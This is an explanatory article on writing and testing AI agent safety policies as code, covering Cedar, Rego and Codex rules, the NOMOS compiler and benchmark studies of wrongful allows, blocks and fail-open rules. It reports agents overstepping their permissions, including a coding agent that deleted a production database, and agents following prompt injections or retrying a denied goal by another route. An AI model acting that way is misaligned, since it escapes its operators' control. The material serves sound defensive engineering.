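# Testing the safety policies of AI agents as code

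## What an agent policy is and why it can have bugs

An agent policy is the set of rules that determines which actions an AI agent may take. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The model outputs a tool call, receives the result, and outputs another call until the task ends. Each tool call names a function, command or service and gives the arguments to run it with. An online shop's customer service agent might have one tool for looking up orders and another for paying refunds. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program picks out the tool calls and runs them, so the shop can check each call before it runs.

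Policy as code means writing such rules in a machine-readable language, keeping them under version control and having a program enforce them. Colleagues can then review a change to the refund limit line by line. Like any software, the rules can also have bugs. A wrong condition in a refund rule may cause the shop to refund money it meant to keep, or to turn away a customer with a valid claim. Engineers have therefore begun to test agent policies much as they test other code, by examining the rules for defects, writing unit tests, running the rules over recorded calls and staging attacks on them.

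The word "policy" has other meanings in the field. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a survey from IBM Research, found that security engineers use it for formal access rules, AI researchers for norms of behaviour such as not flattering the user, and reinforcement learning specialists for a model that has learned certain rules. Rules about tool calls are closest to access rules, because each request is allowed, denied, or referred to a person.

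### Where to put a rule

The easiest place to put a policy is the prompt. A developer adds a sentence such as "never refund more than $500" to the model's standing instructions and relies on the model to comply. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Anyone can write any rule this way, including rules too vague for a program to check, but nothing stops the model from breaking them. Baracaldo's leading example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. She attributes the loss to using a prompt where ordinary access control was needed.

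Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often an agent breaks rules written in its prompt. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service whose airline scenarios come with a written company policy. The agent ran on an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, with the policy in its prompt and no other check. It made 353 calls that changed something, such as a booking, and 234 of them (66.3%) broke a clause of the policy. The rate falls to 36.8% under a more lenient reading of one clause about asking the customer to confirm. When a program checked each call against rules derived from the same policy, only 3 of 116 such calls broke a clause, and task success did not fall. Without the check, a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, did worse, breaking a clause in 86.9% of such calls. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to how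 often a leading model would break the same rules.

Another option is to have a separate model judge each call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers this as auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the reason as approval fatigue, which means that people who must keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. Later figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* fit that explanation. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests.

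A guardrail of this kind can apply rules that no one knows how to write down exactly, but it makes errors. Baracaldo's example of such a rule is "prevent hateful speech", whereas a simple program can match a list of forbidden words. The blog gu-log (2026) summarised Anthropic's own test results from March 2026. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its task, though the 17% is rough because there were so few cases. The system's first stage alone missed fewer of the overeager actions (6.6%) but blocked more of the ordinary calls (8.5%).

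A model's judgment also depends on how fully the rules are written out for it. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026), which presents a framework for vetting tools and authorizing calls to them, had a language model judge 20 test scenarios. The model got all 20 right when its prompt included explicit rules. Given the same facts without those rules, it wrongly refused four and wrongly allowed one.

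The remaining option is to put the rule in a program outside the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, argues for this in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, and it sells a product of this type. Language models do not reliably separate commands from data, so an agent may follow instructions planted in a web page or email that it reads. This attack is known as prompt injection, and a model that is vulnerable to it cannot be relied on to enforce its own limits. AWS also sees problems with the alternatives. A fixed workflow gives up the flexibility that made an agent attractive, and requiring human approval for everything leads to fatigue. Checks inside the code of each tool are sturdier, but they end up scattered over many services, which makes them hard to audit. A single checkpoint between the agent and all its tools avoids these problems,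 though AWS notes in passing that it covers only the traffic that passes through it. An agent that has another way to reach the refund system can bypass the policy.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, which has fixed permission rules as well as the classifier. Instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do, but not what the program around it allows.

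### One tool call, from the agent and back

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the company's version of this checkpoint on 3 March. AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents, and the checkpoint's rules are usually written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access decisions.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent for $120 back on an order from last month. The model writes a call to the refund tool, with the amount and the order date as arguments. The call and a token that identifies the user go to the gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. The gateway is the enforcement point, which means it obtains a decision on the call and acts on it. It passes the request to the policy engine, the program that evaluates the call against the policy. In Cedar's terms, the request has a principal (who is asking),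 an action (which tool), a resource (here, the gateway) and a context, which includes the tool's arguments. The engine returns "allow" or "deny". The gateway forwards the call to the refund tool only if the decision is "allow", and the result then goes back to the agent.

The engine only computes an answer. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that an administrator can set the gateway to record that answer without acting on it. In that mode, even a correct policy doesn't stop any calls.

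AWS's example policy for refunds has two rules. With the product's prefix left off the name of the action, they look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now };

permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };
```

The `permit` rule matches refunds under $500. The `forbid` rule adds 90 days to the order date and matches if the result is in the past. Cedar denies a request if any `forbid` rule matches. If none does, it allows the request when at least one `permit` rule matches. If no rule matches, it denies the request, a convention called default deny. Four requests show how these rules apply.

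| Refund | Age of order | `permit` matches | `forbid` matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 30 days | yes | no | allow |
| $120 | 100 days | yes | yes | deny |
| $650 | 30 days | no | no | deny |
| $500 | 30 days | no | no | deny |

The order of the rules in the file doesn't matter, and one matching `forbid` overrides any number of matching `permit` rules. AWS documents a `forbid` with no conditions as an emergency stop, since it halts every tool call through the gateway. An engine with no policies also denies everything, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*.

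Some inputs to these rules are more trustworthy than others. AWS points out that the user's identity comes from the token, which the model cannot alter, while the tool's arguments come from the model. This hardly matters for the amount if the tool pays out the figure in the call, because the rule has then checked the right number. But the 90-day rule, as written, checks the order date that the agent put in the call. If the agent has the date wrong, or an attacker has persuaded it to give a recent one, the engine will apply the rule to a false date.

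When a Claude Code user refuses a call and adds a comment, the program sends the comment to the model as the reason for the denial, and the model continues working. Its next request may try to reach the same goal another way, so the policy has to cover that request too.

### Languages for policies

By design, Cedar has no loops and its rules cannot change anything outside themselves, so evaluation always finishes, usually in time proportional to the size of the input. These limits also let a program analyze all the requests a policy could receive, as AWS's Cedar Analysis tool does. Cedar cannot express some rules, such as "no transfer without an earlier approval in the same session". For those, AWS offers Dogwood, an open-source language that accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds conditions on the session's history and on the scores of model-based guardrails.

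Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. Programs send it structured data, and it evaluates the data against rules and returns a decision, which can be a plain yes or no or something longer, such as a list of violations. A short rule from Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* allows a request to create a new user:

```
allow if {
    input.path == ["users"]
    input.method == "POST"
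}
```

`allow` is true only if both lines hold. If either fails and no other rule supplies a value, `allow` is undefined, which in Rego is not the same as false. Default deny is built into Cedar, but in Rego the policy writer has to add it with the line `default allow := false`.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses rules written in Starlark, a language that has Python-like syntax and can run without side effects. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, these rules control which commands Codex may run outside its sandbox, the isolated environment where it normally works. Each rule gives the opening words of a command and a decision, which can be `allow`, `prompt` (ask the user) or `forbidden`. When several rules match, the strictest decision applies. A rule with no decision counts as `allow`, so omitting one by mistake can permit a command the author meant to restrict. Rules can include examples of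 commands that should and should not match. OpenAI still labels the feature experimental.

Claude Code's permission rules are entries in a settings file, which teams can keep under version control. The program checks deny rules first, then rules that require the user's approval, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule, which may surprise people used to systems where the more specific rule takes precedence.

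Agent policies have roots in cloud access control and infrastructure as code. Cloud providers had long needed rules about which user or program may access which resource. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* traces default deny and the precedence of `forbid` to more than a decade of experience with Identity and Access Management, the company's access control system. Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers and networks in files from which software then builds them. HashiCorp (2017), which makes such software, released a framework called Sentinel that September and presented policy as code as the next phase after infrastructure as code. It reasoned that automation lets an inexperienced worker or a bad configuration do damage at scale. In Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for building infrastructure, Sentinel checked each planned change before the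 software applied it. HashiCorp told customers to "treat policy like an application", with version control, code review and tests. The same advice applies to agents, where a language model proposes the changes.

### Wrong decisions

A policy can fail by allowing a call that its author meant to stop (a wrongful allow) or by refusing a legitimate call (a wrongful block). Wrongful allows tend to be more dangerous and harder to notice, because the agent carries on as normal, whereas someone usually complains about a wrongful block.

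The AWS document *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a small example of a wrongful block. It states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the Cedar code meant to enforce it uses the condition `context.input.amount < 500`, which blocks a refund of exactly $500. Changing `<` to `<=` fixes the bug. A person reading the code quickly would probably miss the error, because the code is valid, runs without error, and produces the correct result for nearly every amount.

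Wrongful allows often come from rules that are broader than their authors intended or realised. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It reported that 5% allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much because an interpreter will run any program it receives. Many of these users may have wanted that, but a user who meant to allow one Python script and wrote a rule for Python has a policy that permits almost everything.

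The usual argument for rules in a program is that they are deterministic, meaning the same request under the same policy always gets the same decision. This is an advantage over a prompt or a classifier because it makes mistakes reproducible, and so easier to find and test for. But as Ravindran and Deochake write, "determinism is not the same as correctness". A wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact about the request still produces the same wrong decision every time.

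Yu and colleagues ran into a policy bug when they had a language model translate a written policy into rules. The model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past that point. A human employee would have seen at once what the clause meant, but an enforcement program has no such judgment and, in their words, executes the defect "exactly as written".

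Even a perfect policy engine would apply the refund rule that turns away a $500 claim. Cedar's engine has about as much assurance as any policy engine. Its developers wrote a formal model of the language in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved that the model has properties such as default deny. They also test the production engine automatically against the model. This assurance covers how the engine evaluates rules, and the developers explicitly make users responsible for whether the rules express what their organisation wants.

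### When the check itself breaks

Besides deciding wrongly, a check may fail to decide at all because the engine crashes, a network connection drops, or data that a rule needs is missing. A system fails open if it then allows the call, and fails closed if it refuses the call. Failing closed protects the refund account but stops the refund service until the fault ends, while failing open keeps the service running without that protection. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes a fail-closed design in Strands Agents, a framework for building agents. The framework denies all tools if it cannot identify the user.

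One system can fail both open and closed, depending on which part of it breaks. When a Cedar rule causes an error during evaluation, the engine skips it and, according to a comment in Cedar's source code, decides as if the rule did not exist. Skipping a `permit` rule is fail-closed behaviour, since a permission disappears and default deny takes over. Skipping a `forbid` rule is fail-open, since a prohibition disappears. Suppose the shop's refund tool treats the order date as optional, and a call for $120 arrives without one. The missing date causes an error in the 90-day `forbid` rule, so the engine skips it. The `permit` rule for amounts under $500 still matches, and the engine allows the refund, however old the order is.

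## How written rules become executable ones, and what is lost

An organisation usually starts with a document written for its staff, such as an airline's instructions on when a customer may cancel a booking. Someone then has to turn that document into code, in a language such as Cedar or Rego. An engineer can write the rules by hand, or a language model can draft them.

The translation has to meet two conditions, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) call coverage and faithfulness in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the document has at least one rule. If a requirement has no rule, the agent can break it. Faithfulness means that the requirement behind each rule justifies that rule. If it doesn't, the engine enforces a rule that the organisation never made.

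### What a program can enforce

Some requirements cannot become code at all. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed the policies of the benchmarks τ²-bench, CAR-bench (which tests an in-car voice assistant) and MedAgentBench (which tests an assistant for electronic medical records). After excluding sentences that only gave background or that nothing the agent did could satisfy, they judged that a program could enforce 93 of the remaining 126 requirements (74%). Nearly all of these 93 needed only simple checks, mostly of a call's arguments, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

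The other 33 concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or matters that take common sense. For example, the τ²-bench airline policy says "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it", and a program cannot determine what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a more precise rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can check that, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" no longer qualifies.

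Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks for agents and found only seven with a policy precise enough to translate into code. MedAgentBench had no such policy, so they generated one. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 rules, and an automated hazard analysis, which lists possible harms and derives requirements to prevent them, supplied 38 more. Of these 88 rules, 57 were in scope, and 34 of those were enforceable.

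Hong and colleagues then wrote code for 23 of the 34 rules by hand. The benchmark already enforced one of the others, and the remaining ten needed medical knowledge the team did not have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. They also had to change some of the tools. The airline's cancellation tool took only a ticket number, which was not enough to check who owned the ticket, so they added the customer's ID as an argument. They made changes like this to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical ones. The extra checks did not reduce task success. GPT-5 completed 67% of the medical tasks with the checks and 59% with the same set of tools and no checks.

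### From document to rules in four passes

Language models have made it much easier to translate written policies into code. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules at the operating-system level. A coding agent running on GPT-5.5 turned 607 written policies into 1,283 lines of rules for this system in 34 minutes. The compiler could confirm that the rules were valid code, but not that they matched the policies' meaning, so two other model agents cross-checked all the policies and people reviewed a random sample of 100. AWS's AgentCore can also draft Cedar rules from plain English, and the ToolGuard library compiles a policy document into guard code for each tool.

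Even a one-sentence rule can contain several parts that the translator has to separate. *CAR-bench* has a rule that the assistant must close any window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) shows a model splitting such a rule into the tool call that triggers it, the tool that reads the window positions, the fields to check, the comparison ("greater than"), the threshold (20) and the call that closes each matching window.

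NOMOS, the compiler that Yu and colleagues built, restricts the model to one step of four:

1. A program splits the document into clauses and records the section each one came from.
2. A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause.
3. A program checks the candidates, and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with its source sentence, and a report of every repair and rejection.

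Each rule has a type, a condition and a list of tools it guards. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" blocks the call until its condition holds. The compiler turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a forbidden rule that has the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` and guards the tool that changes flights. When data is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a forbidden rule lets it through, much as a skipped `forbid` does in Cedar. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

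The model must choose each condition from a closed vocabulary, which for τ²-bench contains 34 named conditions across three customer service domains. An engineer writes the vocabulary in advance, along with a small program that evaluates each condition. The model may only write "block when" followed by one of these names, and ordinary code then classifies the rule as a forbidden rule or a precondition. Yu and colleagues adopted this restriction after an earlier version, which let the model write rules freely, produced inverted rules in one domain that blocked the case the policy permitted. They report that inverted rules disappeared with the closed vocabulary.

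A model's output can vary between runs even at the setting meant to make it repeatable, so NOMOS runs the extraction step five times and keeps a combination of rule type, condition and tool only if a majority of the runs produced it. The airline policy yielded 79 candidates over the five runs. The checks in the third pass repaired or rejected 29 for structural defects, the vote dropped 3 more, and merging duplicates left the compiler with 10 rules. The retail policy yielded 53 candidates and 5 rules. The vote cannot remove a misreading that the model repeats every time.

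### Drafting rules in a loop

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, give the model more freedom and rely more on criticism of its draft afterwards. Their system takes as input the agent's standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and any policy documents. A program first uses the tool descriptions to build a schema listing the actions and data fields that a Cedar rule may mention. A model, Gemini 3 Pro in their test, then drafts a set of Cedar rules.

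Two critics examine the draft. The "hard" critic is deterministic and uses Cedar's tools to check the syntax, compare the rules with the schema, and look for rules that contradict each other or can never have any effect. It returns its error messages to the drafting model, which gets up to three retries. The "soft" critic is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judges in two stages whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. The drafting model then revises the rules, and the loop ends when a set passes both critics.

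Mondl and colleagues tested the system on the 88-rule medical policy from Hong and colleagues. They applied the resulting Cedar rules to recorded agent runs and counted a run as blocked if the rules would have refused any of its calls. The recordings came from three set-ups. The agent wrote raw web requests in the first, had a separate tool for each type of request in the second, and had those tools with the 23 hand-coded checks added in the third. The recordings covered 300 ordinary tasks and 50 adversarial ones, in which the user tried to get the agent to break the policy.

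| Tasks | Set-up | All runs blocked | Runs with a write attempt blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Separate tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Separate tools and hand-coded checks | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Raw requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Separate tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Separate tools and hand-coded checks | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

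A write attempt is a request to add something to the medical record, such as a prescription. The Cedar rules blocked nearly every run that included one, although none of the 300 ordinary tasks was designed to provoke a violation. Mondl and colleagues take the high block rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded checks. The rules probably do cover more, but the block rates are poor evidence for it, because a rule that refused every write would also produce high block rates. The study set out to measure coverage, not utility, so it did not count how many of the blocks were correct.

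The rules that fired most often suggest that some blocks were correct and others were not. Two rules fired 416 times each. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before a write, and the other requires the user's confirmation, but both test the same flag in the recorded data. Many of these blocks may be correct, since the policy requires confirmation. In live use, though, an agent could respond to a block by asking for confirmation and trying again, which a recording cannot show.

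Other blocks had little to do with the written policy. For a fair comparison with the hand-coded checks, Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further constraints from Hong and colleagues' server code. One of these refuses any service request with a stated priority other than "stat", the medical term for immediate, and it fired 280 times. The written policy forbids marking a request as urgent unless the user asked for it, and the Cedar set also has a rule for this. Together, the two rules block any routine request that states its priority.

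The paper's own figures also contradict its claim that runs without a write attempt cannot be blocked. With separate tools, the rules blocked 173 ordinary runs, 94 of which contained no write. Some rules also apply to reading, including one that stops the agent after a tool error. Based on field testing, Mondl and colleagues warn that developers disable the protection entirely when rules are too restrictive.

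### Rules that depart from their source

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) measure faithfulness more directly in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. They used 714 access control sentences from the requirements documents of a health record system, a course registration system and a conference system. A model filled in a fixed template for each sentence, and a program turned the templates into rules. With a language model's help, the authors then compared each result with its sentence, without knowing which system had produced it. They judged 95.7% of the results faithful, counting minor slips such as a slightly too general name as acceptable.

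The other 31 sentences had more serious errors. In 18 cases, the system recorded a permission or duty only as a fact about what belongs to what. It gave a duty the wrong trigger in 7 cases and dropped a condition in 4. The last two errors were a wrong object and a rule drawn from an empty sentence.

The fixed template had little effect on how accurately the model translated the rules. When Habib and colleagues removed the grammar that held its output to the template, 4.5% of the outputs no longer compiled, but the share that exactly matched a human annotator's rules hardly changed (44.1% without the grammar, 44.5% with it). Structural tests are also weak at finding errors of meaning. In an earlier test, the team altered 120 correct rules so that each covered more than its sentence allowed, for instance a patient's whole record instead of the patient's medical identifier, and structural tests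 caught 11 of them. A check that rewrote each rule as an English sentence and had a model judge whether the source stated it did much better on the 31 real errors. Together with a few simple rule checks, it flagged 26 of them while sending 10.5% of sentences to a person for review.

A correctly read rule can also lose meaning if the target language cannot express all of it. Habib and colleagues exported their rules to the Policy Machine, a policy engine from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which cannot check conditions. For example, a permission to register for courses until registration closes became a permission to register at any time. Losing conditions widened 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%). Their stricter export leaves such permissions out, so the engine refuses the request unless the application checks the condition itself.

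*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes another system for turning policies into rules and lists similar failures. Its model dropped qualifiers, applied rules to the wrong people or situations when the relevant words were elsewhere in the document, and mishandled exceptions within exceptions. It also confused "may", "should" and "shall", which can turn advice into an obligation.

Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the τ²-bench airline policy five times into Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, and tested each version in 15 trials across three new tasks. A hand-written version succeeded in all 15 trials, as did two of the translations. The other three succeeded in 14, 13 and 10. Seven of the eight failures were on the same task, where the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation.

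The policy allows a cancellation on any of several grounds. The customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The main defect was that the translation required a covered reason in every case. In simplified form:

```
policy:       recent OR airline_cancelled OR business
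              OR (insured AND covered_reason)

translation:  covered_reason AND
              (recent OR airline_cancelled OR business OR insured)
```

Before the test, the system had revised each translated rule until the rule agreed with a model that judged calls from recorded conversations. Those recordings contained three attempted cancellations, and the judge marked all three as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have agreed with it on all three. The judge and the translator were also the same model, so the check could not reveal a misreading they shared.

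NOMOS translates the same clause into a rule with a single condition, `cancellation_ineligible`. The model only has to choose the right condition, because an engineer wrote the program that combines the grounds to evaluate it. This prevents the model from combining the grounds wrongly, but it can still attach a correct condition to the wrong tool calls. For example, the airline lets basic economy customers change their cabin but not their flights. The same tool makes both changes, so the compiled rule against modifying basic economy flights also blocked cabin upgrades. Yu and colleagues found four such wrongful blocks when they ran the rules over recorded conversations. Their hand-written rules restricted the tool in the same way, so comparing the two sets could not reveal the error.

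A compiled rule can also enforce less than its clause requires. Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, for which they wrote the policies themselves. In one clause, whether an email could be deleted depended on whether the assistant had sent it. The compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. In attack tests with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the rule let the agent delete 37 of the user's existing emails.

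When a policy is vague, the translator has to add details that it does not contain. The medical policy tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs. Mondl and colleagues' Cedar rules turn this into a ban on requesting more than 50 records at once, a number that does not appear in the policy. That rule fired 139 times. The policy also tells the agent to confirm that a duplicate entry is intended before making it. The Cedar rule forbids all duplicates, because the recordings contained no such confirmation that a rule could test for.

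### Clauses that never become rules

Someone reading the code can see a wrong rule but not a missing one. NOMOS drew candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Some sections may contain nothing a program could enforce, but the retail results show the compiler also missed enforceable clauses. Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 were of two clauses that had no compiled rule. One concerns where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself.

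Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules, which also failed at first to cover either clause properly. They noticed this only when they had a stronger model review a sample of the decisions and then checked the disagreements against the transcripts. After they added two rules to the set, the measured violation rate on retail with NOMOS in place rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed.

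When a written rule is left out of the code, the default determines whether the agent may do what the rule prohibited. Cedar normally denies any action that no rule permits, but the Cedar rule set from Mondl and colleagues starts by permitting everything and then prohibits specific actions. Any prohibition missing from the set therefore becomes a permission. The set has no rules for four of the policy's eight sections, which cover matters such as how the agent presents itself and how it words clinical reasoning. Checking compliance with those sections would require a model to judge the agent's text.

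### Compiled and hand-written rules compared

Yu and colleagues compared three sets of rules for the airline policy, all enforced by the same program. They generated their own set with the small open-weight model that also ran the agent, on their own hardware. A larger commercial model produced the second set through the same compiler, and the third was the hand-written set. The agent attempted 50 tasks five times each.

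| Source of rules | Rules enforced | Average success per trial | Tasks completed in all five trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0 | 39.2% | 20.0% |
| Small local model | 10 | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| Larger commercial model | 14 | 46.4% | 30.0% |
| Written by hand | 16 | 42.8% | 28.0% |

The local model's rules beat the hand-written rules by 4.8 points in average success per trial, the only statistically significant difference among the three rule sets. Yu and colleagues do not claim that the sets are equivalent. With 50 tasks, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of several points. Higher task success also does not mean a more faithful translation. A shorter set has fewer rules that can refuse a call, and the benchmark may not penalise a missing rule that its tasks never test.

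Compiling the rules cost $1.02 with the commercial model and nothing in fees with the local one. Neither figure includes the work an engineer must do on the vocabulary before either model can start. When Yu and colleagues moved from AgentDojo's banking tasks to its messaging, travel and office tasks, they had to add two conditions by hand because the existing ones could not express where a web link or the target of an action had come from.

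## Checking rules before they run

Static validation checks rules for defects without running them on any traffic, so a team can do it as soon as it has a draft. The simplest checks look for misspelled names, while the strongest prove that a property holds for every request a policy could receive.

### Names, types and optional fields

A parser first confirms that the rule is valid code. A validator then compares the rule with a schema of the tools and parameters it may mention. If someone at the shop misspells the refund action as `ProcesRefund`, the rule still parses as Cedar but will never match a call. If that rule is the shop's only `permit` for refunds, the error stops all refunds, and customers soon complain. The same error in a `forbid` removes a prohibition without prompting any complaints.

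Cedar's validator catches misspelled actions, entity types and attributes. It also rejects rules that apply an action to the wrong kind of thing, such as one that lets a file view a user, and rules that compare a numerical job level with the text "14". According to Cedar's documentation, rules that pass don't cause errors at run time, as long as the requests fit the schema.

AgentCore automatically generates its schema from the gateway's list of tools, which follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action and each of its parameters becomes a typed field, so an integer in the tool's description becomes a Cedar `Long`. A rule about a parameter that the tool doesn't have will fail validation.

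Checks catch fewer mistakes in rules that use details from a user's token, such as a customer tier. AgentCore stores these details as tags. A rule looks up a tag by giving its name as text, and a misspelled name is still valid text. The tool list also contains no information about these tags. AWS's *Policy Overview* notes that anyone drafting a policy in plain English has to specify custom tags in the prompt.

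The validator also catches the cause of the fail-open refund described earlier, in which a missing order date made the engine skip the 90-day `forbid`. It rejects a rule that reads an optional field without first using `has` to test whether the field is there. The obvious repair satisfies the validator but still lets the refund through. Here are two ways to write the condition of the `forbid`, with the date arithmetic in words:

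```
when   { context.input has orderDate && (the order is over 90 days old) }

unless { context.input has orderDate && (the order is within 90 days) }
```

The `when` and `unless` versions both pass validation. If the date is missing, the `when` condition is false, so the `forbid` doesn't match and the `permit` for small amounts allows the refund, as before. The `unless` version forbids every refund that lacks a recent date, including those with no date.

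### Rules that make a task impossible

A rule that mentions only real tools can still make the agent's job impossible. The third pass of NOMOS, the compiler from Yu and colleagues, looks for such rules among the candidates drafted by a language model. Its inputs are the candidate rule, the tool schema and two tables that an engineer prepares along with the vocabulary of conditions. One table lists the tools that can change each condition, and the other lists the arguments that each condition reads. The checks only compare sets of names, so they take milliseconds and don't need a solver or a model.

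The rule mentioned earlier that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated came from the retail policy of τ²-bench. There, authenticating a customer means finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. Together with the engineer's table, the rule looks like this:

```
block while:                the user is not authenticated
tools blocked:              all
tools that authenticate:    find_user_id_by_email
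                            find_user_id_by_name_zip
```

Suppose a customer gives her email address and the agent calls `find_user_id_by_email`. She isn't authenticated yet, so the program blocks the call. She therefore stays unauthenticated, and the program also blocks the other authentication lookup and everything else the agent tries. Yu and colleagues call this defect self-blocking. The compiler repairs it by exempting any tool that could lift the block. The final rule covers ten tools, including those for viewing orders and returning items, but neither authentication lookup.

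The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking. The model also attached this requirement to eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so a customer would have had to give approval before the agent could check a flight's status. The compiler restricts confirmation rules to tools that change something.

Another defect is an argument mismatch, where a condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't take. The retail policy requires the agent to put all the items it will change into one list before making the call. The model applied the resulting condition to tools that change an order's address or payment method, neither of which takes a list of items. The condition could never be evaluated properly for those tools, so it would have blocked them permanently. The compiler removed the rule from them and kept it for exchanging and modifying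 items.

A condition is unsatisfiable if no available tool can fulfil it. For example, the model drafted authentication rules for the airline, but none of the airline's tools can authenticate anyone. Removing a tool from such a rule would not make the condition satisfiable, so the compiler rejects the whole rule.

Finally, an unscoped wildcard is a rule that covers every tool even though its condition doesn't apply to all of them. One candidate rule, for example, concerned eligibility for compensation but named no tool. The compiler rejects a wildcard unless its condition can sensibly apply to every tool, such as a condition requiring authentication.

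| Defect | Airline candidates | Retail candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-blocking | 0 | 4 |
| Confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Argument mismatch | 8 | 1 |
| Unsatisfiable condition | 5 | 0 |
| Unscoped wildcard | 11 | 2 |
| All defects | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

These figures count candidates from five runs over the same document, so one misreading can appear several times. Five of the airline candidates, for example, attached the insurance clause to the tool that changes flights. The compiler rejected no candidates for naming a tool that didn't exist, so checking that the named tools exist would have found none of these defects.

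Removing a bad rule can leave its clause unenforced, since NOMOS allows any call that no rule blocks. Clauses can also go unenforced when two rules require contradictory statuses before a tool may run, for example that an order is both pending and delivered. When the program loads a file with such a conflict, it detaches the tool from both rules. The tool then works again, but without either status check.

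### When a mismatch switches a rule off

In the airline and retail versions of NOMOS, a rule that reads a missing argument blocks too much. In the version for AgentDojo's prompt injection tests, a forbidden rule with the same mistake never blocks anything, because its condition counts as false when the argument is missing.

One condition was meant to stop the agent from sending things to unknown recipients. It checked an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument is called `recipients`, so rules using this condition let every email through. In AgentDojo's office suite, the compiler attached rules to tools in six places, and five of them were inactive for similar reasons. Attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases with the policy, about the same as the 7.3% without one.

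Yu and colleagues added a check that compares the arguments a condition reads with the ones the tool accepts. When they don't match, the compiler substitutes a broader condition if it has one, and otherwise drops the rule for that tool. The broader condition checks whether the user named the target of the action, regardless of what that argument is called.

AgentDojo's messaging suite shows the effect of this repair most clearly, because the rules were otherwise identical before and after it. The number of attacks that ran fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. With no policy, it was 90.5%. Many legitimate tasks in the suite involve posting to a channel or opening a link that the agent finds by reading messages, and the repaired rule blocks these along with the attacks. The broken rule had let some of them through, so it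 was harder to see how poorly the restriction suited the work.

### What ships without the checks

To see what the checks prevent, Yu and colleagues repeatedly compiled a separate pool of 69 airline and 46 retail candidates, switching off one check at a time. A program then counted the finished rules that could never work, because they blocked the only tools that could lift the block, had a condition no tool could satisfy, or read an argument the tool didn't take.

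| Check switched off | Airline rules that cannot function | Retail rules that cannot function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
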